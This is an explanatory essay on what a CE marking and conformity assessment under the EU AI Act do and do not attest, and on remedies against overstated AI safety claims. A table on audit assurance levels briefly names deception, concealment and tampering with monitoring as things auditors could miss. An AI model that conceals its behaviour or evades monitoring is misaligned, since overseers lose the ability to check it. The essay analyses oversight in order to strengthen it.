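Short explanations worked better in Schwartz and Woloshin's experiment. It was prompted by drugs such as Zetia and Vytorin, which lower cholesterol and earned $1.8 billion in 2007 before a study found that they had no clinical benefit. Participants chose between a drug that lowered cholesterol and one that reduced heart attacks, and then between a new heartburn drug and one that the FDA had approved eight years earlier. One group got no explanation, and another read that a better test result, such as lower cholesterol, does not always mean better health and that it takes time to establish the safety of new drugs. A third group read the same explanation along with advice, such as asking for a drug with a longer track record.

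| | No explanation | Explanation only | Explanation and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the drug that reduced heart attacks | 59% | 71% | 71% |
| Chose the older heartburn drug | 34% | 53% | 53% |
| Thought the older heartburn drug was safer | 31% | 45% | 46% |

Without an explanation, 41% chose the less certain cholesterol drug and 66% chose the less certain heartburn drug. The explanations reduced those shares to 29% and 47%, changing the choice of roughly three in ten people who would otherwise have chosen the less certain drug in each case. Adding advice to the explanations did not change the choices further, which is useful for certifiers and regulators who want to state a limit without telling people what to buy. The choices were hypothetical, as Medical Xpress notes.

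The drug explanations may have worked better than the supplement disclaimer because they gave people a concrete reason to prefer one of two options just as they were choosing. The disclaimer is a fixed formula that people see on product after product, and it doesn't mention what an evaluation might have found. Concrete wording also did better in the FTC's test of environmental claims. No single experiment has compared these kinds of wording on a safety certificate, so it is a reasonable guess that concrete wording would work better there too. If so, "tested on 2,000 archived X-rays, not in a working hospital" should correct more readers than "certification does not guarantee safety".

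Changing what people believe may do little to change what they do. Kesselheim and colleagues also showed their doctors one of four versions of an imaginary FDA press release about a new lung cancer drug, which the agency had approved because it shrank tumours. Calling the drug a breakthrough made almost no difference when the release already gave the facts. Adding a warning that nobody knew the drug's effect on survival reduced the share who saw strong evidence of benefit from 61% to 48%. Yet 89% of the doctors who read the warning would still suggest the drug to patients with late-stage lung cancer, compared with 93% of those who read the facts alone. That may be a reasonable decision when a patient has few other options. Half of the doctors who read the warning also agreed that the drug improves survival, which is harder to explain.

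## What a conformity assessment under the EU AI Act attests

Under the EU AI Act, the CE marking that Europeans know from toys and phone chargers will also appear on software that ranks job applicants. Companies don't have to put it there yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. Regulators and companies therefore still have time to prevent most misreadings of the marking.

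### From classification to registration

The provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, first decides whether the system is high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows two ways a system can qualify. Its use may appear in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. Or the system may be a product that requires outside assessment under another EU law, such as medical software, or a safety component of such a product. For example, software that stops lift doors closing on a passenger is a safety component, but software that only saves electricity in the lift is not.

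A provider can also conclude that its system is exempt although its use is on the list. For example, recruitment software that only converts applications to a common format performs a narrow procedural task and is probably exempt, but software that ranks applicants is high-risk because the exemption never covers systems that profile people. The provider makes this decision alone, but has to document its reasons and register the exempt system in an EU database. The law firm Cooley reports that the European Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement and that the legislators refused. The Commission was also due to publish guidelines with examples by 2 February 2026, but in June *EU AI Act* (2026), a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, still described a draft.

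A high-risk system must meet the requirements of Articles 8 to 15. The provider must run a risk management process, use relevant and sufficiently representative data, write technical documentation and build the system to keep logs automatically. It must supply instructions for use that give the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits, and design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Under Article 15, the system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity".

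The Act gives no figure for an appropriate level of accuracy. The provider chooses its measures and thresholds before testing, and someone, usually the provider, must judge the remaining risk acceptable. As with UL 3115, a buyer therefore cannot tell from conformity alone how well a ranking program performs. However, the provider must declare the program's accuracy in the instructions, where a buyer can find it.

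Article 43 determines who checks all this.

| System | Who carries out the assessment | What accompanies the system |
|---|---|---|
| Most uses in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants | The provider | The provider's declaration and a CE marking without a number |
| Biometric systems in Annex III, such as remote facial recognition | The provider if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, otherwise a notified body | The same, plus the notified body's number if one took part |
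| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | The same, plus the notified body's number if one took part |

When the provider assesses its own system, a procedure called internal control, it checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, that its technical documentation shows the system meets the requirements, and that the system's design and monitoring match that documentation. Nobody outside the company has to test the system or read the documentation before the first sale.

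A notified body, by contrast, audits the provider's quality management system and reviews the technical documentation. It can demand more tests, and carries out its own if the provider's do not satisfy it. For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisor does this instead. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the 2026 changes, explains that a new list of codes defines which types of system each notified body may assess. A body designated only for emotion recognition, for example, could not assess remote facial recognition.

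Without harmonised standards or common specifications to follow, the provider of a facial recognition system must have a notified body assess it, while the provider of a ranking program can assess its own system whether or not any standard exists. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to other uses in Annex III, but must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

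The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which states that the system meets the requirements, and keeps it available to the authorities for ten years. It affixes the CE marking, digitally if the system is supplied digitally, and registers most Annex III systems in the EU database. The public cannot see the entries for police and migration systems, and systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers. An entry in the database, like registration with the FDA, is not an approval, since the database includes both systems that providers consider high-risk and systems they have judged exempt.

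### What the assessment covers, and for how long

The assessment applies to a system's intended purpose, which the Act defines by the provider's documentation, instructions, and "promotional or sales materials and statements". If a provider assesses a program for ranking applicants for shop jobs and then advertises it for choosing whom to dismiss, the provider has changed the intended purpose and needs a new assessment. The FDA treats advertised uses of medical devices similarly.

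The provider must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, for example by an employer who stops reading the applications that the program ranks low. The assessment therefore covers somewhat more than the intended purpose, but this does not make the misuse acceptable. Under Article 25, a user can also become the provider of a high-risk system and have to assess it, as when a company turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking its own applicants.

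A change to the system requires a new assessment only if it is a "substantial modification", meaning one that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Suppose the ranking program agrees with experienced recruiters on 88% of test applications, and its documentation provides for monthly retraining that keeps the figure above 85%. A retrained version that scores 86% is a planned change and needs no new assessment, much as under the FDA's change control plans.

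Now suppose the supplier of the program's language model replaces the model, and agreement on applications from non-native speakers falls from 87% to 70%. The provider did not plan for this, and the program may no longer be accurate enough, so a new assessment is probably due. But the provider could miss the fall if it checks only the overall average. If non-native speakers are one applicant in ten and nothing else changes, the average drops by only 1.7 points, to 86.3%, which is still within the plan.

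Certificates from notified bodies last at most four years for systems with an Annex III use and five years for AI in regulated products. Self-assessment is the least independent kind of assessment and the only one without a time limit, because it produces no certificate that could expire. The provider must keep its declaration up to date and monitor the system after sale, but a ranking program that received its CE marking in December 2027 could still carry it in 2035 without anyone outside the company having looked at it.

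Buyers could also misread a missing CE marking. The Act does not cover most systems already on the market when its duties start, unless the provider later makes significant changes to their design. If a provider lawfully sold one copy of a program in November 2027, it can keep selling the unchanged program without an assessment. In 2029 an employer may therefore be choosing between two legal programs, only one of which has the marking. Providers and users of older systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

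### What a harmonised standard adds

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that, once cited in the EU's Official Journal, gives systems that follow it a presumption of conformity, so an authority that doubts a system complies has to show why. Article 40 limits the presumption to the requirements that the standard covers. Following a cybersecurity standard, for example, creates no presumption that a system's training data are representative.

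The standards are late. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, had an original deadline of April 2025 and a new one of August 2026, according to the Council of the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission reviews each finished standard against the Act before citing it. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, dates the first citation to 14 October 2026, for EN 18286, which covers the provider's quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *prEN 18282* (2026), which matter more to a product's performance, were still drafts in May, when the organisations sent them out for comment. *prEN 18282* concerns cybersecurity and has a listed publication date of January 2027.

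CEN and CENELEC already claim a good deal for EN 18286 in their announcements. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "This standard changes everything", and *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) promises consumers "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". The standard may well have that effect in time, since providers with good procedures probably make fewer mistakes. But its requirements apply to a company's procedures, and the second notice presents them as a benefit of the products, as several companies did with their ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Those certificates give no presumption of conformity under the Act, because the Official Journal has not cited ISO/IEC 42001.

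The later standards may also reach the Official Journal with some objections unanswered. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that AI standards could skip the final vote if the enquiry, the earlier round of national comments, had a positive outcome. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry will be left for the next version. The organisations call this exceptional and temporary, and it is a defensible way to meet a deadline. But a provider could follow an edition that reviewers wanted to correct and still receive the full presumption of conformity for the requirements that edition covers.

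### Self-declaration taken for approval

On a ranking program, the CE marking will mean that the provider has assessed its own product and accepts responsibility for the result. The most likely misreading is that an EU authority has approved the system. For the marking, the AI Act refers to Article 30 of Regulation 765/2008, the EU's general law on the subject. Under that article, a manufacturer who affixes the marking indicates that it takes responsibility for the product's conformity with the laws that require the marking.

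Article 30 also restricts scope creep by prohibiting other markings, signs or inscriptions on a product that are likely to mislead people about the meaning or form of the CE marking. It requires member states to penalise improper use of the CE marking. A badge reading "EU-approved AI" next to the CE marking would clearly violate the prohibition. Because only the CE marking may attest conformity with the laws that provide for it, a private seal for "AI Act conformity" on a high-risk system would be hard to defend.

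These rules cover what companies put on the product. A salesperson's claim that the EU has checked the software falls under general advertising law instead.

When a notified body is responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the CE marking. The provider must also print the number in any promotional material that mentions that the system meets the requirements for the marking. A missing number means that the provider assessed the system itself, but only buyers who know this can tell the two kinds of assessment apart. The number also does not prove that anybody tested the product, as the case of the PIP breast implants showed.

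Consumer groups have long objected to treating the CE marking as a label for shoppers. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, argues that the marking is a manufacturer's declaration meant for the authorities, and that shoppers should not take it as a sign of safety or quality. This is the right reading of the law, but the marking is visible on the product, and few shoppers know whom it is meant for. The problem is different for high-risk AI systems because most buyers are employers, banks and public bodies, which can ask for the instructions and the declaration. Job applicants and borrowers will rarely see the marking, and may hear of it only when someone cites it to defend a decision about them.

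The declaration is still worth more than a voluntary promise, because a provider that makes it falsely risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, and the authorities can demand the supporting documents. How much a buyer should rely on it depends on whether the authorities actually request those documents.

### One marking for several laws

A product that falls under several EU laws carries a single CE marking for all of them, and usually a single declaration that names them. Many of these markings will also cover the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires secure design and updates in connected products, starting nine days after the first high-risk duties. The table shows what the marking would mean on four hypothetical products.

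| Product and first sale | Laws behind the CE marking | Has anyone assessed the AI under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless headphones with AI noise reduction, January 2028 | Radio-equipment law and the Cyber Resilience Act, among others | No, the AI is not high-risk |
| Installable program that ranks job applicants, January 2028 | AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, the provider |
| Software that detects collapsed lungs, June 2028 | Medical-device law | No, the duties start in August |
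| Software that detects collapsed lungs, September 2028 | Medical-device law and AI Act | Yes, the provider and a notified body |

The CE marking on the headphones is the easiest to misread, because a shopper who sees "AI" and "CE" on the same box may conclude that the AI has passed an examination under the AI Act. The marking has nothing to do with the AI. The two lung programs would carry the same marking, except perhaps for the notified body's number, but the September marking covers requirements that the June one does not.

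The amended AI Act explicitly treats a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions as also meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, to the extent that the system's declaration covers that requirement. Providers therefore do not have to prove the same thing twice. The equivalence applies only to cybersecurity, so evidence that a ranking program resists hackers does not help to show that it ranks fairly.

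The 2026 amendments removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. A factory robot's CE marking will then cover its AI without an AI Act assessment, so anyone who wants to know what a marking covers will need to check the declaration of conformity.

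### A conforming system in the hands of its user

If an employer faces a complaint about its ranking program, the program's conformity with the AI Act does not show that the employer used it lawfully. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs at two shops, and both shops use the same program, with the same declaration of conformity, to score each applicant out of 100. One shop invites everybody with at least 50 points, which is 300 men (60%) and 270 women (54%). The other has fewer vacancies and invites only those with at least 80 points, which is 50 men (10%) and 30 women (6%). Because the shops use different cutoffs, women are 90% as likely as men to be invited at the first shop and only 60% as likely at the second.

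Under EU equality law, an apparently neutral practice that puts women at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can show that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Whether an employer can justify a cut-off score this way depends on the job and on whether a high score predicts good work in it. The provider cannot know this when it signs the declaration of conformity. At most, it can test several cut-offs and use the instructions to report the differences, which the Act requires only "when appropriate".

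According to the AI Act's preamble, classifying a system as high-risk does not mean that its use is lawful under other EU or national law. The Act also requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. The provider's conformity assessment, completed before the first sale, covers none of these duties.

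The declaration could encourage the misreading because, if a system processes personal data, the provider must also declare that the system complies with EU data-protection law. The provider can answer for how the program stores and protects data, but not for whether the shop had a legal basis for collecting an applicant's details or deleted them on time.

### The model inside the system

Many high-risk systems will run on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, that another company supplies. The conformity assessment covers the system and its intended purpose. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which do not include a conformity assessment or a CE marking. A CE marking on the ranking program is therefore not evidence of how the same model behaves in a chatbot that gives medical advice.

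The marking gives limited, indirect evidence about the model. The provider of the ranking program has to show that the whole program is accurate and secure enough, which requires testing how the model ranks applicants. The model's supplier must agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs. But the provider tests the model for only one task, and only in the version available at the time.

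Model developers can also cite the general-purpose AI code of practice. Signatories commit to documenting their models and respecting copyright, and those with the most capable models also commit to managing "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report published by DG CNECT, the Commission's technology department, examines Commitment 8, which requires a developer to decide who oversees, owns, monitors and provides assurance about systemic risk, and to give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power. The report discusses how to interpret the commitment and what developers should do first, which suggests that two signatories could meet it in rather different ways.

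A company that signs the code promises to work in a certain way, and nobody has to examine a model before the company signs. The preamble to the European Union's 2026 regulation says such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. The Commission does assess whether the code is adequate for meeting the Act's obligations, and it monitors whether signatories achieve the code's aims. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise that it "follows a code of practice endorsed by the European Commission", and some customers would take this to mean that the Commission had endorsed the model.

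Developers can still rely on the code to show that they meet their obligations until harmonised standards for general-purpose models exist. The code also gives customers a reason to ask for the documents a developer has promised to keep, but it cannot replace an assessment of the system they plan to buy.

### Can product-safety methods attest respect for rights?

The AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. It mostly uses the methods of EU product-safety law, in which a maker assesses its product against set requirements, often using technical standards, and then affixes a marking. Since the Commission's first proposal, legal scholars have disputed whether these methods suit fundamental rights. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that much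 of the real rule-making would fall to private standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit (2025) argued that the Act combines product safety and fundamental rights in a way that fits neither well.

Critics object that the AI Act applies the product-safety idea of acceptable remaining risk to rights. Engineers can agree on an acceptable chance that a kettle will overheat, and a laboratory can measure it on a sample of kettles. But whether a decision violates somebody's right often depends on the reason for it and on who made it. The two shops used the same scores, so no test of the program before sale could have shown whether the second shop's cut-off was discriminatory. Only an inquiry into that shop's vacancies could have shown this.

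Defenders of the Act can reply that many violations start in the product. If few women appear in the training data, the ranking program may rank women badly wherever it is used, and only the provider can correct that. The logs and technical documentation can also supply the evidence an applicant needs to challenge a decision. Under Article 77, authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain such documents through the market supervisor. The Commission can also adopt its own specifications if it finds that the standards bodies' standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns" and expects no suitable replacement within a reasonable time.

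The reply is a good argument that the assessment will reduce violations. The critics can also be right, because they object to a different claim, that the result shows the system respects people's rights. The assessment can attest that a provider examined its data for bias, tested its system and designed it for human oversight. A buyer who takes it to show that the system doesn't discriminate is inferring a broader property than the assessment covers.

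The critics' complaint about the standards bodies also has some recent support. On 27 November, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Consumers have had some say, though, since ANEC took part in the work on EN 18286 from the beginning.

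The Act addresses the problem of context mainly through the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27, which some deployers must carry out before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how they will use it, which groups it may affect, how it could harm those groups, and what they will do if it does. The shops' case needs this kind of inquiry, but the duty applies only to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. A private shop that ranks job applicants is exempt. Deployers with the duty may, in similar cases, rely on an assessment that the provider has already carried out, which can again leave out the context of their own use.

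Better standards could narrow the dispute by specifying how to measure the difference between men's and women's invitation rates, at how many cut-offs, and on how many test applications. Providers would then publish comparable figures, and employers could choose a program and a cut-off with some idea of the consequences. A court would still have to decide whether a particular difference was justified, given what the job involved.

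## Stating what an AI Act assessment covers and what it does not

Employers who buy a CE-marked program for ranking job applicants can read its purpose, accuracy and known limits in the instructions for use. The marking itself includes none of this, and the applicants will probably never see the instructions. Seven remedies could bring people's understanding of the marking closer to what the provider or notified body found, though none protects all five dimensions of scope.

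### A scope line beside the mark

The issuer of a mark can print a sentence beside it stating what the assessors checked, as UL does on some Classified products. Similarly, in its Green Guides on environmental marketing, the US Federal Trade Commission advises sellers not to use an environmental seal that does not convey why the product earned it.

The Green Guides also cover seals that companies award to themselves. In one example, a paint advertisement features a "GreenLogo" seal, and shoppers would probably assume that an independent expert had evaluated the paint. If the manufacturer awarded the seal itself, it must say so clearly and limit the seal to specific benefits.

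The CE marking on a ranking program resembles the GreenLogo seal because the provider affixes it after assessing its own product, though unlike the paint maker, the provider risks a large fine if its declaration is false. Readers are likely to think, wrongly, that an authority approved the program or that the marking covers other uses. A short line such as "The maker assessed this program for ranking shop-job applicants" would correct both misreadings. It preserves the intended use and the strength of the evidence, but is too short to include the version, the test results or a date.

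Under the Green Guides, a seller may leave details to a web page only if readers don't need them to avoid being misled. By that test, the assessor and the use belong beside the marking, and the number of test applications can go online.

Many readers will ignore the line, as many ignore the disclaimer on supplements. But a line that says specifically who checked what should still correct some readers' misunderstandings, as specific wording did in the FTC's survey.

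### A register entry or a fact label

Details that don't fit beside the mark can go in a public register. The AI Act already has one for most systems in its Annex III. A provider must enter the system's name and intended purpose, and normally copies of the declaration and the instructions for use. If a notified body took part, the entry also gives the certificate's number and expiry date. These entries help keep claims from being stretched to other systems or uses or, for certified systems, past the certificate's expiry.

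In Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, the duty to register high-risk systems covers only those in Annex III. The X-ray software is high-risk because it is a medical device, so its AI Act assessment would not appear in the register. The Act also requires notified bodies to report suspended and withdrawn certificates to the authorities and to one another, but not to buyers.

A fact label presents similar information to the people a system affects. In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, Yoo, Stroud and colleagues (2025) showed 18 US heart patients prototype labels for two hypothetical products, a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heart rhythm and a tool that predicts low blood pressure during surgery. Each label had eight screens, which covered topics including accuracy, limitations and regulatory status. Most patients liked the labels, and several valued the frank list of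 limitations. But one called the label "too much reading for a patient" and preferred a short paragraph or a talk with a doctor.

Half of the patients said regulatory status raised or lowered their trust, and some seemed to stop evaluating the product once they saw the FDA had cleared it. The label encouraged this by presenting clearance, which is only a finding of substantial equivalence, as a sign of safety and effectiveness. One patient gave "safe and effective" as a reason for trust. Clinicians and regulatory experts had reviewed the prototypes, so even a carefully written label meant to prevent misreading can broaden a claim.

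The label's headline figure had a similar problem. The label gave the app's accuracy as 84%, meaning that 84 of every 100 alerts were right. That share depends on how common the condition is among the app's users, as the two hospitals with the X-ray software showed. It would probably be lower for a younger group of users.

Few people will check a register or scroll through eight screens. A register can still work if a few people check it on behalf of many others. A trade union can look up the program an employer uses, and a journalist who can quickly find out that the provider assessed itself is less likely to write "EU-approved".

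Labels need a short first layer with more detail behind it. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends interactive labels that suit different readers. Fischer and colleagues showed 16 people who work with or study AI a label modelled on the EU's energy labels. The interviewees found it easier to understand than research papers and technical documentation, but some misunderstood parts of it. They were divided over whether companies should certify themselves or leave it to a third party.

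### Expiry dates and version binding

An issuer can tie an attestation to one version of a product, so that the attestation lapses when the product changes, and add an expiry date in case nobody notices a change. Brundage and colleagues propose a stricter form for frontier AI, called live certification. Each certificate would identify the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model, and define which changes are significant. After a significant change, auditors would flag or downgrade the certificate until they had reviewed it.

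A certificate for the ranking program would have to identify the language model, its instructions and the rules that turn its answers into scores. The model's version number would not be enough, because the same model can behave differently after its developer edits the standing instructions, loosens a filter or gives it a new tool. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift.

An expiry date alone is a poor substitute for tying a certificate to a specific version of the program. Suppose a provider updates its program every two weeks, and each update has a 3% chance of moving its accuracy outside the certified range without anyone noticing. After a year, or 26 updates, the chance that the certificate still describes the program is 0.97 to the power of 26, or about 45%. After four years, the longest a notified body's certificate for an Annex III system can last without renewal, it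 is about 4%.

Developers can object that they would have to delay updates, including security fixes, or pay for repeated reassessments. Brundage and colleagues concede that there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger recertification. The AI Act lets the provider and the assessor reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on which changes are allowed, and the instructions for use must list these planned changes. The limits need care, because in the earlier example the program became much worse for non-native speakers while its average performance stayed within the plan. A separate minimum for each large group would have revealed the decline.

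### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident auditors are in their conclusions about a frontier AI company.

| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment, and systems the company does not disclose |
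| AAL-2 | Several months | $1 million or more | Long-running concealment, and problems in areas they did not sample |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought that only AAL-1 was achievable immediately, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become feasible in 2027 with significant investment.

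Stating the assurance level helps prevent a claim from overstating the strength of its evidence. But people tend to read levels as degrees of safety, as many Australians did with the four security shields. That would be badly wrong here, because an auditor could conclude at a high level of assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A higher AAL also means both stronger evidence and an audit that extends from one system towards the whole company, whereas a higher Common Criteria level means only stronger evidence for the same claims.

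Auditors can avoid much of this confusion by publishing the level only together with their conclusion. In Brundage and colleagues' example for AAL-1, the auditors used the company's programming interface for three weeks and found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Readers would learn far more from that conclusion than from "AAL-1 audited".

Few makers of ranking programs could afford even an AAL-1 audit. For ordinary high-risk systems, it would be enough to describe the assessment as "maker's own assessment", "independent review of the maker's documents" or "independent testing".

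### Claims worded with their conditions

Lee and colleagues explain that a claim in a safety case is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object, and that it holds only for a stated context. A company can write its product claims the same way. For example, it could write, "Version 2.1 finds about 90% of collapsed lungs in adults, provided the images come from the listed types of X-ray machine and a radiologist also reads each one."

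Stating the conditions mainly helps keep the claim within the system's intended use, because a hospital can compare them with its own wards. It also helps show when the claim is out of date in ways that tying it to a version would miss, because a hospital that buys new X-ray machines can see that the claim may no longer hold.

Comparisons also need stated conditions. Lee and colleagues note that many AI systems are judged against people or older systems that nobody formally certified. A claim that software is "as good as a radiologist" means little unless the company identifies the radiologists, the images and the reading time allowed per image.

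Conditions can also help a maker avoid blame. The evaluation of Windows 2000 assumed a well-run network, so a customer whose network was badly run could not rely on the certificate. The remedy is to explain what happens when a condition fails. At the second hospital in the earlier example, the software missed 20 collapsed lungs. If a radiologist reads every image and finds 18 of them, two patients remain undiagnosed, but if nobody reads the unflagged images, all 20 do. The AI Act supports this approach by requiring the instructions to describe the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse.

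### Keeping the mark out of consumer advertising

Lawmakers could keep the CE marking on products but prohibit sellers from using it in advertisements to consumers. This would mainly limit scope creep in the property dimension, because consumers could no longer mistake the marking in an advertisement for a promise of general safety. It also fits the view of consumer groups that the marking is meant for the authorities.

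The AI Act implicitly allows sellers to mention the CE marking in promotional material, because it requires any material that does so to include the notified body's number. The United States banned device advertising from mentioning FDA approval until 1997.

A ban would also hide useful information from buyers while older systems without the marking remain on sale beside newly assessed ones. A better rule would let sellers mention the marking if they include the scope line.

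### Raising the requirements

The remaining remedy is to change the requirements so that the broad reading of a certificate is closer to true. If hospitals assume that certified X-ray software detects small collapsed lungs as well as large ones, the scheme can set a minimum performance for small ones. If they assume that the software has been tried on a ward, the scheme can require a ward trial. These requirements guard against scope creep in the property and strength-of-evidence dimensions, even when people never read the scope.

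A mark is harder to make accurate when readers take it to promise many qualities. Suppose readers take it to promise ten, and assessors check each one well enough that 95% of marked products have it. If failures of different qualities are unrelated, only about 60% of marked products have all ten (0.95 to the power of 10). To raise that to 95%, each quality would have to be present in about 99.5% of marked products. The figure would be higher than 60% if the same products tended to lack several qualities.

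Stricter requirements cost money and delay useful products, and no test before sale can cover every use. For example, a provider cannot know which cut-off score a shop will choose. Regulators can limit the cost by surveying what people believe a mark covers and adding requirements only for the most common and dangerous misunderstandings. The case for adding requirements is strongest where the people at risk, such as patients and job applicants, don't choose the product and can't read its documents.

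### Two legal models

The seven remedies mostly give people more information, while rules against widened claims penalise the seller. Under the Green Guides, as the EarthSmart example showed, the seller is responsible for the broad reading of a certificate as well as its printed words.

An example in the Green Guides closely resembles how AI companies cite codes of practice. A lighting manufacturer belongs to the "EcoFriendly Building Association" and displays its seal, but the association has not evaluated the lights. The FTC would consider this deceptive unless the company explained that the association "has not evaluated this product" and limited its claims to benefits it could prove. A developer that signs the EU's code for general-purpose models could add a similar sentence when it cites the code.

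The European Union's Directive 2024/825, which now applies, takes a firmer approach. It adds whole-product environmental claims based on a single aspect to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive's list of practices that are unlawful in all circumstances. The list now also includes:

- making a generic claim such as "eco-friendly" without recognised excellent performance relevant to the claim
- displaying a sustainability label that neither a certification scheme nor a public authority stands behind

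The ban on generic claims does not apply if the seller specifies the claim in clear and prominent terms on the same medium. For example, "climate-friendly packaging" is generic, but a seller may state what share of the energy used to make the packaging was renewable. A detail that appears only on a linked page does not make the claim on the package specific.

The evidence must also support the whole claim. An official energy rating can support "energy efficient" but not "responsible", because "responsible" also covers social matters. By the same reasoning, good accuracy figures could not support "responsible AI".

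### A rule for AI safety claims

A similar rule for AI would first need a definition. An AI safety claim could be any commercial message, not required by law, that states or implies that an AI system or its maker is safe, secure, fair or trustworthy. Like the directive's definition of an environmental claim, this one should include logos and product names, or a company could simply call its software "SafeScan". The rule could then prohibit sellers from:

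1. making a safety claim about a whole system or company when the evidence concerns only one property, version or use
2. describing a system as "safe AI" or "certified AI" without stating, on the same medium, which property somebody assessed, for which use, and who assessed it
3. presenting a maker's own assessment, or a certificate for a management system, as an independent finding about the product
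4. displaying a voluntary AI safety label without a certification scheme that has public requirements and independent monitoring
5. presenting conformity that the law requires of every competing product as a special feature of their own

The directive requires monitors to be independent of both the seller and the scheme owner, which could exclude some existing marks. UL 3115 would have difficulty meeting that condition because UL both writes the requirements and decides which products meet them.

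The directive's exception for excellent performance has no obvious counterpart for AI, because no authority awards an official top class for AI safety as the energy label does with its A rating. Every general safety claim would therefore need an explanation beside it. Some companies might respond by saying nothing about safety, but that would be a loss only if they also dropped specific claims, which would remain lawful.

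### What existing EU law already covers

The AI Act leaves consumer-protection law in force, including the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which applies to products of every kind. Under the directive, a trader may not mislead consumers about a product's benefits and risks, its fitness for purpose or the results of tests on it. This covers an advertisement that presents a narrow test of a health app as proof of general safety. But authorities have to show in each case that the advertisement was likely to deceive the average consumer and affect their decision. They would not have to show this if the directive listed the practice as prohibited.

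One entry on the list already covers the worst claims. It prohibits traders from claiming that a public or private body has approved a product when it has not, so a company may not sell consumers a self-assessed app as "EU-approved". It also prohibits claiming an approval without complying with its terms. This appears to help certifiers, because a consumer advertisement that omits a scope line required by their terms would break the law as well as the contract.

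The European Outdoor Group's *EU publishes FAQ on Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition*, a summary of the Commission's answers, confirms that Directive 2024/825 applies only to sales by businesses to consumers. Hospitals and employers, the main buyers of high-risk AI, fall under a separate directive on misleading advertising, which has no list of claims that are always unlawful. The consumer rules also do not protect rejected job applicants, because an employer who tells them that the EU certified its ranking program is not trying to sell them anything.

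The AI Act has no equivalent to Article 7 of the EU's medical-device regulation, which prohibits claims that may mislead a user or patient about a device's purpose, safety or performance, including by suggesting uses outside its intended purpose. Article 7 applies to advertisements aimed at hospitals as well as patients. Adding a similar article to the AI Act would be the simplest way to extend this protection to all high-risk systems, and it could also cover what employers and other deployers tell the people affected.

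### What the AI Act permits now

Providers can adopt most of the remedies voluntarily. The general EU rules on the CE marking allow other inscriptions beside it as long as they don't mislead people about the marking or obscure it.

| Remedy | What providers can do now | What the Commission could do under the Act | What would need new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope line | Print an accurate line beside the marking | Publish model wording | Making the line compulsory |
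| Register or fact label | Register most Annex III systems, as they must, and publish a label for any system | Publish a template for labels | Registering AI in regulated products |
| Expiry and version | Name the version in the declaration and set a review date | Explain which changes need a new assessment | An expiry date for self-assessments |
| Levels of assurance | State who assessed the system and how | Recommend standard phrases | Official levels |
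| Conditional claims | Include the conditions in instructions and advertisements | Publish model instructions | Compulsory conditions in advertisements |
| No consumer advertising | Leave the marking out | Advise against using it | A ban |
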